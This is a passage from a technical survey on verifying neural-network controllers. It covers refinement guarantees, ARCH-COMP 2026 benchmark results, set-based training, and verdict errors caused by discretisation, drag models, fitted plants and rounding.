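| Attitude control | 5,823 s | 7,350 s | 3,459 s |

On the unicycle, FABRIC was 4 to 8 times faster than forward analysis across the three controllers, although it ran only the last 3 of 50 steps backwards. But one forward run checks both properties, while FABRIC needs a separate backward run for each. When both are required, FABRIC is only 2 to 4 times faster on the unicycle, and on attitude control it takes about twice as long as forward analysis. On an easy problem such as TORA, the extra backward work takes more time than it saves.

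### When refinement is certain to end

Refinement is guaranteed to settle some questions if the horizon is finite, the initial set is closed and bounded, and the plant and controller are continuous. The enclosure errors must also go to zero as the cells shrink, and the program must eventually split every undecided cell and compute as precisely as needed.

Under these conditions, the program always proves safety for a system that is safe with some margin, because the surplus eventually shrinks below that margin. If some run enters the interior of the unsafe set, so do runs from nearby initial states, and the program will eventually test one of them or find a cell from which every run is unsafe.

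There is no such guarantee when the true set only touches the unsafe set. Suppose the quadratic system is unsafe when x(1) ≤ −0.0625. The only violation starts at exactly x(0) = 0.25, and a random search is practically certain to miss it. Even if the program tries that state, a validated simulation with any numerical error returns an interval that lies partly on the safe side.

If only values strictly below −0.0625 are unsafe, the system is safe but has no margin. Independent intervals can never prove safety here, because the lower bound for a cell that contains 0.25 is below −0.0625 however narrow the cell is. A tangent proves safety only if it touches the curve at exactly 0.25. Even then, OVERT's allowance for rounding errors would make the proof fail, because it lowers every lower bound slightly.

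A small margin can make a guaranteed proof impractical. If the threshold is 0.001 below the true minimum, independent intervals need about 500 equal cells, while midpoint tangents need at most 16. If a system with six uncertain variables needed the same number of divisions for each variable, the totals would be about 10¹⁶ cells with independent intervals and at most about 17 million with midpoint tangents.

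A tool may also fail to meet the conditions. CLIPPER's proofs are sound, but splitting along a fixed grid cannot make an enclosure tighter than the facets it started with. Unless CLIPPER also refines the grid, it could split forever without proving that a safe system is safe. Refining only the neurons has a similar limit, because the error from a nonlinear plant remains after every ReLU is decided. With an unlimited horizon, Schilling and Zimmermann's theorem rules out any procedure that always ends with the right answer, even for a linear plant.

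## How current tools fare on the same benchmarks

Developers usually test their tools on their own versions of a problem, so their results are hard to compare. ARCH-COMP runs different tools on a common set of problems. In July 2026, Sasaki and colleagues published the results of its eighth competition for neural-network controllers. The four participating tools were CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach.

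### The benchmarks and the conditions

The competition has 12 benchmarks, from cruise control to a quadrotor with 12 state variables. Some have several controllers or starting conditions, which makes 23 instances. Eight of these are versions of one aircraft collision-avoidance problem. The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and not all use ReLUs. The quadrotor's controller uses the sigmoid function, and the spacecraft's uses the hyperbolic tangent (tanh).

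All tools run on the same server, with a 64-core processor and 995 GB of memory. Their times are only roughly comparable, because the tools use different programming languages and some analyse many parts of the initial set in parallel. CROWN-Reach and immrax can also use graphics processors, but the published server specification does not list one.

The developers choose different settings for each benchmark. JuliaReach's error tolerance, for example, ranges from 10⁻⁹ for the pendulums to 0.5 for the spacecraft. The results therefore show what each tool can do when experts tune it, and the times presumably exclude that tuning. Sasaki and colleagues stress that the competition does not aim to rank the tools, and that the choice of benchmarks may favour some of them.

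| Tool | Verified | Falsified | Unknown | No entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 | 17 |

A missing entry can mean that a tool does not support the problem or that it failed, so these counts are not success rates. One of CORA's 14 proofs covers only part of the initial set. The two "falsified" verdicts from the tool immrax contradict the other tools' proofs because immrax analyses a different version of the loop, in which the controller reacts continuously.

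Together, the tools settled 21 of the 23 instances, proving 14 safe and 7 unsafe. Only spacecraft docking and the cart-pole remain open.

### When one tool is undecided and another proves safety

If one tool returns "unknown" and another proves the same specification for the same system, over-approximation kept the first tool from proving it. A sound proof rules out any real violation, so any unsafe states in the first tool's computed set must be unreachable.

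The tools' results differed on one of the two double-pendulum controllers, which the competition calls "less robust". The pendulum has two links with a motor at each joint. Both angles and both angular velocities start between 1 and 1.3, and all four must stay between −1.7 and 2 for one second, or 20 control steps. CORA stopped after 6 seconds without an answer. CROWN-Reach proved the specification in 67 seconds by splitting the initial set into 225 subsets, and JuliaReach proved it in 825 seconds using 72 subsets.

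The two successful tools split the variables differently. CROWN-Reach split each angle into five parts and each velocity into three. JuliaReach split each angle into two parts, one velocity into three and the other into six. The error may therefore come from different places in the two tools. CORA's developers tuned it to balance precision and time, so it might also have succeeded with more splitting.

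(The "more robust" controller is the one that fails its specification, but it faces a stricter test. Its four variables must stay between −1.5 and 1.5, although for only 0.4 seconds.)

In the quadrotor benchmark, the drone's position and velocity start within 0.4 of zero in each direction, and it has to climb to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach also proved it, but needed 1,024 subsets and 3,466 seconds, about 100 times as long. JuliaReach reached no verdict. CORA was the most effective tool here, although it was the only one of the three to reach no verdict on the double pendulum. Its quadrotor result also depends on the set-up, since CORA did not find a proof in CLIPPER's discrete-time tests.

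JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor safe only when all six uncertain variables started within 0.004 of zero, which took about 10 seconds. Covering the full initial set would take a trillion (100⁶) boxes of this size and, at 10 seconds each, more than 300,000 years of computing. Somewhat larger boxes might also have worked, but even a much faster computer would not make covering the full set practical.

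The 2026 results contain five "unknown" verdicts. Proofs from other tools show that two were false alarms, and the other three concern the two open benchmarks. None has so far been traced to a real violation. The tools found all the known violations in under 7 seconds, so unsafe systems in this collection have usually been easy to identify. An "unknown" here is therefore more likely to be a false alarm than a missed violation, but this may not hold for systems whose violations are rare.

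A disagreement between two tools does not show which part of the analysis caused the excess, because the tools differ in many ways at once. Xie and Alanwar compare Taylor and Chebyshev methods that differ only in how they approximate functions that are not polynomials. Both methods use the same kind of set, time steps and rules for simplifying sets. So when switching to Chebyshev polynomials turned an "unknown" into a proof, the Taylor approximation must have been the obstacle.

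### Different controllers for the same plant

TORA, the cart with a rotating weight inside, comes with three controllers. JuliaReach had to split the initial set into 240 boxes for the ReLU controller and took 66 seconds. It needed no splitting for the sigmoid and tanh controllers and took less than 0.2 seconds for each.

The three tasks are different, which may partly explain why the ReLU controller appears much harder to verify in these figures. The ReLU controller acts once a second and has to keep the state within a safe box for 20 seconds. The other two act every half second and have to reach a goal within 5 seconds.

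The ReLU controller also has a much larger initial set. Each of its four state variables has a range of 0.1. For the other two controllers, three ranges are 0.02 and one is 0.03, which makes their initial set about 400 times smaller by volume. JuliaReach splits the ReLU controller's set into 240 boxes of 0.025 × 0.025 × 0.033 × 0.02, each slightly larger than the entire initial set for the other controllers. The larger initial set could account for most of the splitting.

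NNV showed the opposite pattern in the 2025 competition, which used the same benchmarks (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). NNV split the initial set into 384 boxes for the sigmoid controller and 768 for the tanh controller, but Manzanas Lopez and colleagues mention no splitting for the ReLU controller. NNV took 25 seconds for the ReLU controller, 64 for the tanh controller and 118 for the sigmoid controller. A likely reason is that its star sets suit the straight pieces of a ReLU better than the curve of a sigmoid.

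The 2026 benchmark description lists sigmoid hidden layers for both of the smaller TORA controllers, but the results list one of them as "ReLU/tanh". That controller's activation functions are therefore uncertain, so TORA does not show whether ReLU controllers are harder to verify in general.

### Spacecraft docking

In the docking benchmark, a small spacecraft approaches another one and must slow down as it gets closer. Its speed limit in metres per second is

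0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

where the distance is in metres. The spacecraft has to obey this limit for 40 seconds, with a new command every second. It starts 70 to 106 metres away along each of two axes, with a velocity of up to 0.28 metres per second in either direction along each axis.

CORA's simulations looked stable, but its computed reachable set grew explosively, and CORA returned "unknown" after 95 seconds. JuliaReach's result was also inconclusive. CROWN-Reach and immrax have no entry.

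Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit, the only specification of its kind in the competition. This cannot fully explain CORA's result, because the specification does not affect how the reachable set grows. The plant is linear, so the growth probably comes from the analysis of the controller, which has 512 tanh neurons, or from how CORA combines it with the plant.

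The safety margin is also very small from the start. At the closest starting point, 99 metres away, the speed limit is 0.403 metres per second and the fastest permitted starting speed is 0.396 metres per second, a margin of less than 2 per cent. Even a slight over-approximation can therefore make the proof fail.

JuliaReach proved the specification after its developers halved the range of starting velocities. The highest starting speed in the reduced range is 0.198 metres per second, less than half the limit at the closest starting point. No tool has proved or refuted the original specification, so the controller may violate it for a small part of the initial set.

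### The cart-pole

A cart-pole is a pole hinged to a cart that moves back and forth to keep the pole upright. In this benchmark, the cart's position and the pole's angle start within 0.1 of zero. Between 8 and 10 seconds later, the position, the angle and the pole's angular velocity must all be within 0.001 of zero. The computed set must shrink to a hundredth of its initial width in position and angle, so even a small error left at the end would prevent a proof.

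The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times over the horizon, compared with 50 for cruise control and 40 for docking. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high frequency makes the analysis more conservative and stops most tools from succeeding.

CORA proved the specification in 227 seconds, but only for an initial set with 40 per cent of the original width in each of its four dimensions. The reduced set has less than 3 per cent of the original volume. CROWN-Reach returned "unknown" on the benchmark, which its results list as "Balancing".

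Boxes the size of CORA's would cover the original initial set with three along each dimension, or 81 in total. If each took as long to verify as CORA's, the computation would take about five hours. But CORA's box lies in the middle of that set, where the pole is nearly upright and the cart is near its target. The outer boxes may be harder to verify, and some could contain real violations.

### Training a controller to be easier to verify

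The navigation benchmark tests whether training can make verification easier. A robot starts near the point (3, 3), has to avoid a square obstacle between it and the origin, and must be close to the origin after 6 seconds. The benchmark has two ReLU controllers of the same size, each with a tanh output layer, one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other with set-based training.

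| Tool | Ordinary training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 subsets | 22 s, 25 subsets |
| JuliaReach | no proof | 7.6 s |
| immrax | no entry | 33 s, 225 subsets |

Both controllers are safe, so JuliaReach's failure on the first was due to over-approximation. CORA could verify that controller only by splitting the initial set recursively.

**Set-based training** penalises a network for producing a wide range of outputs from similar inputs. Koller, Ladner and Althoff developed it for classifiers (*Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, 2024), and Wendl, Koller and colleagues adapted it to controllers (*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

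In ordinary training, the program passes one input at a time through the network and adjusts the weights to improve the output. In set-based training, it surrounds each input with a small box and passes the whole box through the network as a zonotope, much as a verifier would. This gives an enclosure of all the outputs that the box can produce. For a network with one output and a target value t, the quantity to minimise is

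½(c − t)² + (η/ε) ln d

where c is the centre of the output enclosure, d is its width, ε is half the width of the input box, and η sets the weight of the second term. The first term moves the centre towards the target, and the second makes the enclosure narrower. Each output in the enclosure has its own gradient, so training can push high outputs down and low outputs up at the same time.

Wendl and colleagues use this formula for the critic, a second network that estimates the future reward during training. For the controller, they replace the first term with one that increases the estimated reward.

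Koller and colleagues explain that most verification methods become more conservative as their sets grow. In a closed loop, a narrow range of commands also keeps the next set of states small, which limits the error at every later step.

The earlier loop with next state x + u shows the penalty's benefit and its drawback. If the controller is u = −kx, an input box of half-width ε gives an output range of width 2kε, so a smaller k reduces the penalty. After ten steps, a verifier that treats the command as independent of the state gets a set 58 times as wide as the initial one with k = 0.5, but only 2.6 times as wide with k = 0.1. However, the controller with k = 0.1 brings the true state only about two thirds of the way to zero in those ten steps, while the one with k = 0.5 brings it almost all the way.

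Wendl and colleagues saw the same trade-off with a drone that moves only up and down. With their most robust controller, the drone climbed more slowly and reached its goal later. They also warn that such controllers can do worse than ordinary ones when disturbances are small or absent.

The benefit of set-based training is not limited to one tool. CORA gained the most, with a proof about 180 times faster, and the training may have favoured it because CORA's developers helped create the method and both use zonotopes. But CROWN-Reach was also six times faster on the second controller, and JuliaReach, which had no proof for the first, verified the second in under 8 seconds. In 2025, NNV likewise verified only the second controller. We cannot tell from a single pair of controllers how large the benefit usually is.

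On other tasks, the controllers Wendl and colleagues trained remained verifiable with errors in the measured state up to nine times as large as the other training methods allowed. One alternative, adversarial training, exposes the network to individual inputs chosen to make it fail. This helped against the kinds of attack used in training but did not improve the worst-case performance that CORA could prove.

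On the navigation task, the simpler version of set-based training took 1.9 times as long as ordinary training, and the version that also passes sets through the critic took 5.3 times as long. Neither version guarantees a safe controller, so the trained controller still needs verification.

A controller that is hard to verify may also be fragile in practice. In one of Wendl and colleagues' demonstrations, small errors in the measured state made a robot with an ordinarily trained controller hit the obstacle. The competition's version has no measurement errors, so its ordinarily trained controller can be safe.

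### Little change since 2025

The 2025 competition used the same 12 benchmarks and server. The four tools that returned in 2026 gave the same verdict in all 68 of their entries. NNV did not return, but it had not settled any instance that the other tools left open. Docking was already unsolved in 2025, and CORA needed the smaller initial set for the cart-pole that year too. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues counted only one more verified instance in 2025 than in 2024.

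The main improvement in 2026 was that JuliaReach became faster on some problems. Its developers rewrote the software that handles Taylor models, partly because changes to the Julia compiler had slowed it down. The double-pendulum proof went from 40 minutes to 14, and the proof for TORA's ReLU controller went from 232 seconds to 66. Other problems, including attitude control and the robust navigation controller, took longer than before.

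Faster software allows more splitting, but the quadrotor has six uncertain variables, so using three times as many boxes makes each box only about 17 per cent narrower in every dimension.

Sasaki and colleagues kept the benchmarks unchanged to make progress easier to follow from year to year. They now suggest adding larger networks, more complex plants and harder specifications. Verifiers that examine a network without a plant can already handle much larger networks than those in the competition.

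## Violations that depend on how the system is modelled

A counterexample can follow the analysed equations exactly and still be false, because the equations differ from the system they model. Refinement cannot remove such a **model-induced violation**, since tighter bounds only bring the computed set closer to the reachable set of the wrong equations.

This kind of mismatch can also hide real violations. A proof covers every behaviour that the equations allow, but the physical system may behave in ways they leave out.

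### The same benchmarks in discrete and continuous time

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER, their branch-and-bound verifier, on discrete-time versions of the ARCH-COMP benchmarks. Four specifications fail in these versions. The airplane's specification also fails in continuous time. The other three are for the single pendulum and two of the TORA controllers. In the 2026 competition, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved these three for continuous motion under a controller that holds each command until the next reading.

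The initial sets, horizons and requirements are the same in both papers:

| | Single pendulum | TORA, two smaller controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Initial set | angle 1 to 1.175, angular velocity 0 to 0.2 | x₁ from −0.77 to −0.75, x₂ from −0.45 to −0.43, x₃ from 0.51 to 0.54, x₄ from −0.3 to −0.28 |
| Control step | 0.05 s | 0.5 s |
| Horizon | 1 s (20 steps) | 5 s (10 steps) |
| Requirement | angle between 0 and 1 from 0.5 s onwards | reach x₁ from −0.1 to 0.2 and x₂ from −0.9 to −0.6 |
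| Discrete time | fails | fails |
| Continuous time | three tools proved it | three tools proved it |

The difference lies in the motion during a control step. The discrete-time versions approximate it with a single forward Euler step.

Suppose the pendulum starts at the upper corner of its initial set, with an angle of 1.175 and an angular velocity of 0.2, and the controller's torque gives it a constant acceleration of −2.3. In one time step, Euler's method moves the angle by 0.05 × 0.2, to 1.185. The real pendulum slows down during the step, so its angle is lower by ½ × 2.3 × 0.05², or about 0.003. After ten steps the difference is 0.029. The true angle is 0.988, which satisfies the requirement, but the Euler angle is 1.016, which violates it. The actual controller varies its torque, so these numbers only illustrate how small an error can change the verdict.

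Even a verifier that computed the Euler angle exactly would get 1.016. Dividing each control step into ten Euler steps would reduce the error to about 0.003.

No controller can reach the goal in the Euler version of TORA. The first two state variables describe the cart, and the controller affects them only through the small term 0.1 sin x₃. Without that term, the cart state's true distance from the origin would stay constant, but each Euler step of 0.5 seconds multiplies it by √1.25, or about 1.118. The small term can change the distance by at most 0.05 per step. The cart state starts at least 0.864 from the origin, so after two steps its distance is at least 0.97, and it keeps growing. Every point of the goal is within 0.922 of the origin. At the start and after one step, x₁ is still below −0.7, far from the goal.

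This argument uses the step length that Akinwande and colleagues print, which may not be the one they used. For the ReLU controller of TORA, they list a step of 1 second. With that step, the centre of the initial set reaches x₁ = −2.65 after three steps under any controller, which is outside the permitted range of −2 to 2. Yet they report that five tools certify this specification, so the experiment cannot have used the printed equations and settings. The same may be true of the other two TORA instances.

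Both comparisons included CROWN-Reach. To run it on the discrete-time benchmarks, Akinwande and colleagues removed the part that encloses the motion within a time step, because the Euler equations have no such motion. The tool's competition proof for the pendulum and the failure of the Euler version can therefore both be correct. Sidrane and colleagues warn that a continuous-time system and its discretised version are "fundamentally different, and not directly comparable".

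Even two discrete-time studies can give different problems the same name. The OVERT paper's TORA requirement covers 15 steps of 0.1 seconds, or 1.5 seconds, while the competition's covers 20 seconds. The paper's cruise-control equations also have twice as much drag as the competition's.

### Continuous and sampled feedback

In the competition, immrax analysed continuous feedback because it did not support held commands, and the pendulum fails its specification under continuous feedback. Sasaki and colleagues report a simulation from the upper corner of the initial set in which the angle is still too large after 0.5 seconds. The three proofs for the sampled loop cover the same starting state, so with held commands the angle does fall within the limit in time.

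A controller with more recent information can do worse, as in the following simple example. Let ẋ = u and u = −x, with x(0) = 1, and require x to be at most 0.55 after half a second.

- If the controller holds its first command, u = −1, for the whole half second, x falls to 0.5 and meets the requirement.
- If the controller reacts continuously, it pushes less and less as x falls. The state is then e^(−0.5), or about 0.607, and violates the requirement.

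The pendulum's controller may behave the same way, with a held command prolonging the strong initial push. Sasaki and colleagues do not explain the difference.

Modelling feedback as continuous can also make an unsafe loop look safe. With the stronger controller u = −5x, the continuous loop moves steadily towards zero. If the controller holds each command for half a second, the state is multiplied by −1.5 at every step and grows without limit. A proof for continuous feedback therefore does not cover a sampled controller. Other tools proved immrax's four verified instances with held commands, so this caused no wrong conclusion in the competition.

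### Conflicting reports on attitude control

The attitude-control benchmark is harder to interpret. A network applies torques to a rotating body, which must avoid a small unsafe set for 3 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues add to the benchmark's description: "We want to show that the above specification does not hold." CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach nevertheless proved that it holds.

In the entry for immrax, the results table marks the specification as falsified, but the tool's developers write in the accompanying text that they verified the benchmark. Elsewhere in the report, Sasaki and colleagues list attitude control among the cases where continuous feedback changes the outcome.

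The continuous loop may be unsafe, or the mark in the table may be a mistake. The developers may also have used "verify" to mean that they confirmed the expected violation. They describe a violating run for the pendulum but none for attitude control. In the discrete-time tests by Akinwande and colleagues, immrax, CLIPPER and CROWN-Reach all certified the specification. There is therefore strong evidence that the system is safe with sampled control, and the only evidence of a violation with continuous control is the mark in the table.

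### A small drag term in cruise control

A mismatch in the plant model appears to have a large effect in the 2020 cruise-control study by Tran and colleagues. Without drag, the only "safe" verdicts were for lead speeds of at least 27 metres per second, and adding drag changed all of them to "unsafe".

Tran and colleagues call this result surprising. They attribute it to having trained the controller on the linear plant, which makes it perform much worse once there is friction. They take it as a general warning about controllers trained in simulation, since a simulated plant always differs somewhat from the real one.

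The drag in this study seems too weak to explain the result, although the warning is reasonable. At 30 metres per second, drag lowers a car's acceleration by at most 0.045 metres per second squared, which shifts its position by less than half a metre over 5 seconds. Drag on the lead car can shorten the gap by that amount. Drag on the following car lengthens the gap and, by slowing the car, reduces the required distance. If the controller gave the same commands as before, the safety margin would therefore shrink by less than half a metre.

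After 5 seconds, a lead car that started at 29 metres per second is 10 metres further ahead than one that started at 27. The loop without drag was safe even at 27, so losing half a metre to drag should not make the loop unsafe at 29 unless the controller responds very strongly to slightly different readings.

Time is also modelled differently in the two plants, but this is unlikely to be the cause. Tran and colleagues discretised the linear plant with a zero-order hold, which assumes a constant command during each step. For a linear plant, this gives the exact state at every sampling time, unlike Euler's method.

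NNV bases its "unsafe" verdicts on simulation runs that violate the safety property, but the paper's cruise-control section includes no such runs for the plant with drag. It plots two cases, and the one for lead speeds of 29 to 30 metres per second shows a safe loop, so it must come from the linear plant. Without an initial state to replay, a reader cannot tell whether the controller is unusually sensitive or something else in the set-up changed.

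### Plant models fitted to data

Engineers sometimes have no reliable equations for the plant, so they fit a model to recorded or simulated behaviour. In their 2019 study of emergency braking, for example, Tran and colleagues obtained the car's linear model from the CARLA simulator and added a trained network that converts braking force into acceleration.

To check the combined model, they ran it and CARLA from the same initial states and compared the results. They judged from the plots that the model captured the car's behaviour very well, but they did not use the comparison to derive a bound on the remaining error. Their reachable sets can therefore be exact for the fitted model and still omit states that the simulated car could reach.

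Small errors can add up over a long braking manoeuvre. If the model's acceleration were wrong by 0.1 metres per second squared for 8.5 seconds, and the controller did not correct the error, the predicted position would be off by 3.6 metres. That is more than the 1.88 metres left between the car and the obstacle in the study's 8.5-second test run. A real controller would correct part of the error because it keeps measuring the distance, but the comparison of runs does not show how much.

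A fitted model without an error bound can prove neither safety nor a violation in the real plant. A violation in the model can still suggest where to test, and FlexiFal and Synthify use their surrogates this way.

Testing more points does not by itself bound a model's error. A model that is accurate to within 0.01 at every tested state could have a larger error between those states. To rule this out, an engineer needs to know how quickly both the plant and the model can change from one state to another. For the real plant, this has to come from physics or from an explicit assumption.

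### Rounding errors

Verification theory usually treats numbers as exact, but computers round them. In the common 64-bit format, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004. If values above 0.3 are unsafe, this sum produces a false violation. Rounding can also make a program miss a real violation. If values of 0.8 and above are unsafe, 0.1 + 0.7 should count as a violation, but the computed sum is 0.7999999999999999.

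Errors this small matter only when the safety margin is almost zero or when later computations amplify them. Rounding probably explains why NNV's huge sets did not contain the true states in Sidrane and colleagues' pendulum test. A set that does not contain the true states can miss the unsafe set, and the tool would then report an invalid proof of safety.

With outward rounding, the program rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the result of each operation contains the exact value. JuliaReach's plant analysis builds on interval arithmetic, which can include such rounding.

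OVERT moves its bounds on nonlinear functions slightly outwards. When the optimisation solver minimises a state variable, it tracks the best solution found so far and a lower bound on the minimum. As a further precaution, OVERT uses the lower bound, which gives a slightly larger set. This protection is not complete, because the solver also computes the lower bound with rounded numbers.

Converting a network between file formats can also introduce small differences. For their comparison, Akinwande and colleagues converted the controllers to immrax's format and checked that the outputs matched those of their own version to within 0.0001. Without amplification, a constant torque error of this size would change the pendulum's angle by about 0.0001 radians after half a second. This is far too small to explain the disagreements described above, but it could matter for a specification with no margin.

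### Including the mismatch in the analysis

If engineers can bound the difference between the equations and the real system, they can add it to the equations as a disturbance. The verifier then has to prove safety for every disturbance within the bound, so a proof covers the real system.

The cruise-control study could have used this approach. A verifier could add an unknown term between −0.1 and 0 to the linear equation for the rate of change of acceleration. This range covers the drag at any speed up to 31.6 metres per second, so a proof for the linear plant with this disturbance would apply with or without drag.

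**Guaranteed discretisation** treats the Euler error in the same way. In the pendulum example, Euler's method for the angle omits half the acceleration times the square of the step length. If a program can show that the acceleration stays between −2.4 and −2.2 during a step, the omitted term lies between −0.0030 and −0.00275. Adding this interval to the Euler angle encloses the true angle at the next reading. The angular velocity needs its own interval when the acceleration varies. To prove safety between readings, the program also has to enclose the angle throughout each step, as CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach do in continuous time.

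Akinwande and colleagues' method allows disturbances, but they list only zero disturbances for the benchmarks, except for a tiny one to the unicycle's speed, taken from the original benchmark. CLIPPER's proofs in those tests therefore apply to the Euler-discretised equations and do not cover the discretisation error.

A tool that supports only continuous feedback could treat the hold as a measurement error. A held command is the network's response to a slightly older state, so the error is at most the distance the state can move during one control step. If the pendulum turns at no more than 1 radian per second and the control step is 0.05 seconds, the angle the controller uses differs from the current angle by at most 0.05 radians. The error in angular velocity would need a similar bound.

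These additions enlarge the computed set and can produce new spurious counterexamples of the ordinary kind. Refinement can remove the excess that the verifier adds, but shrinking the disturbance itself requires better measurements, a more accurate plant model or shorter integration steps.

An engineer can also check a reported violation with less work by confirming the run in the analysed equations with a validated simulation, then replaying it from the same initial state in a more accurate model that includes the actual hold, drag and delays. If the violation appears only in the analysed equations, those equations need to change, and further refinement would be wasted. If it appears in both models, the evidence is only as reliable as the more accurate one.

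A safety proof covers every run of the model, so it cannot be checked by replaying a single run. If the equations omit some of the system's behaviour, safe replays in a better model do not show that the system is safe, because an untested run may be unsafe.
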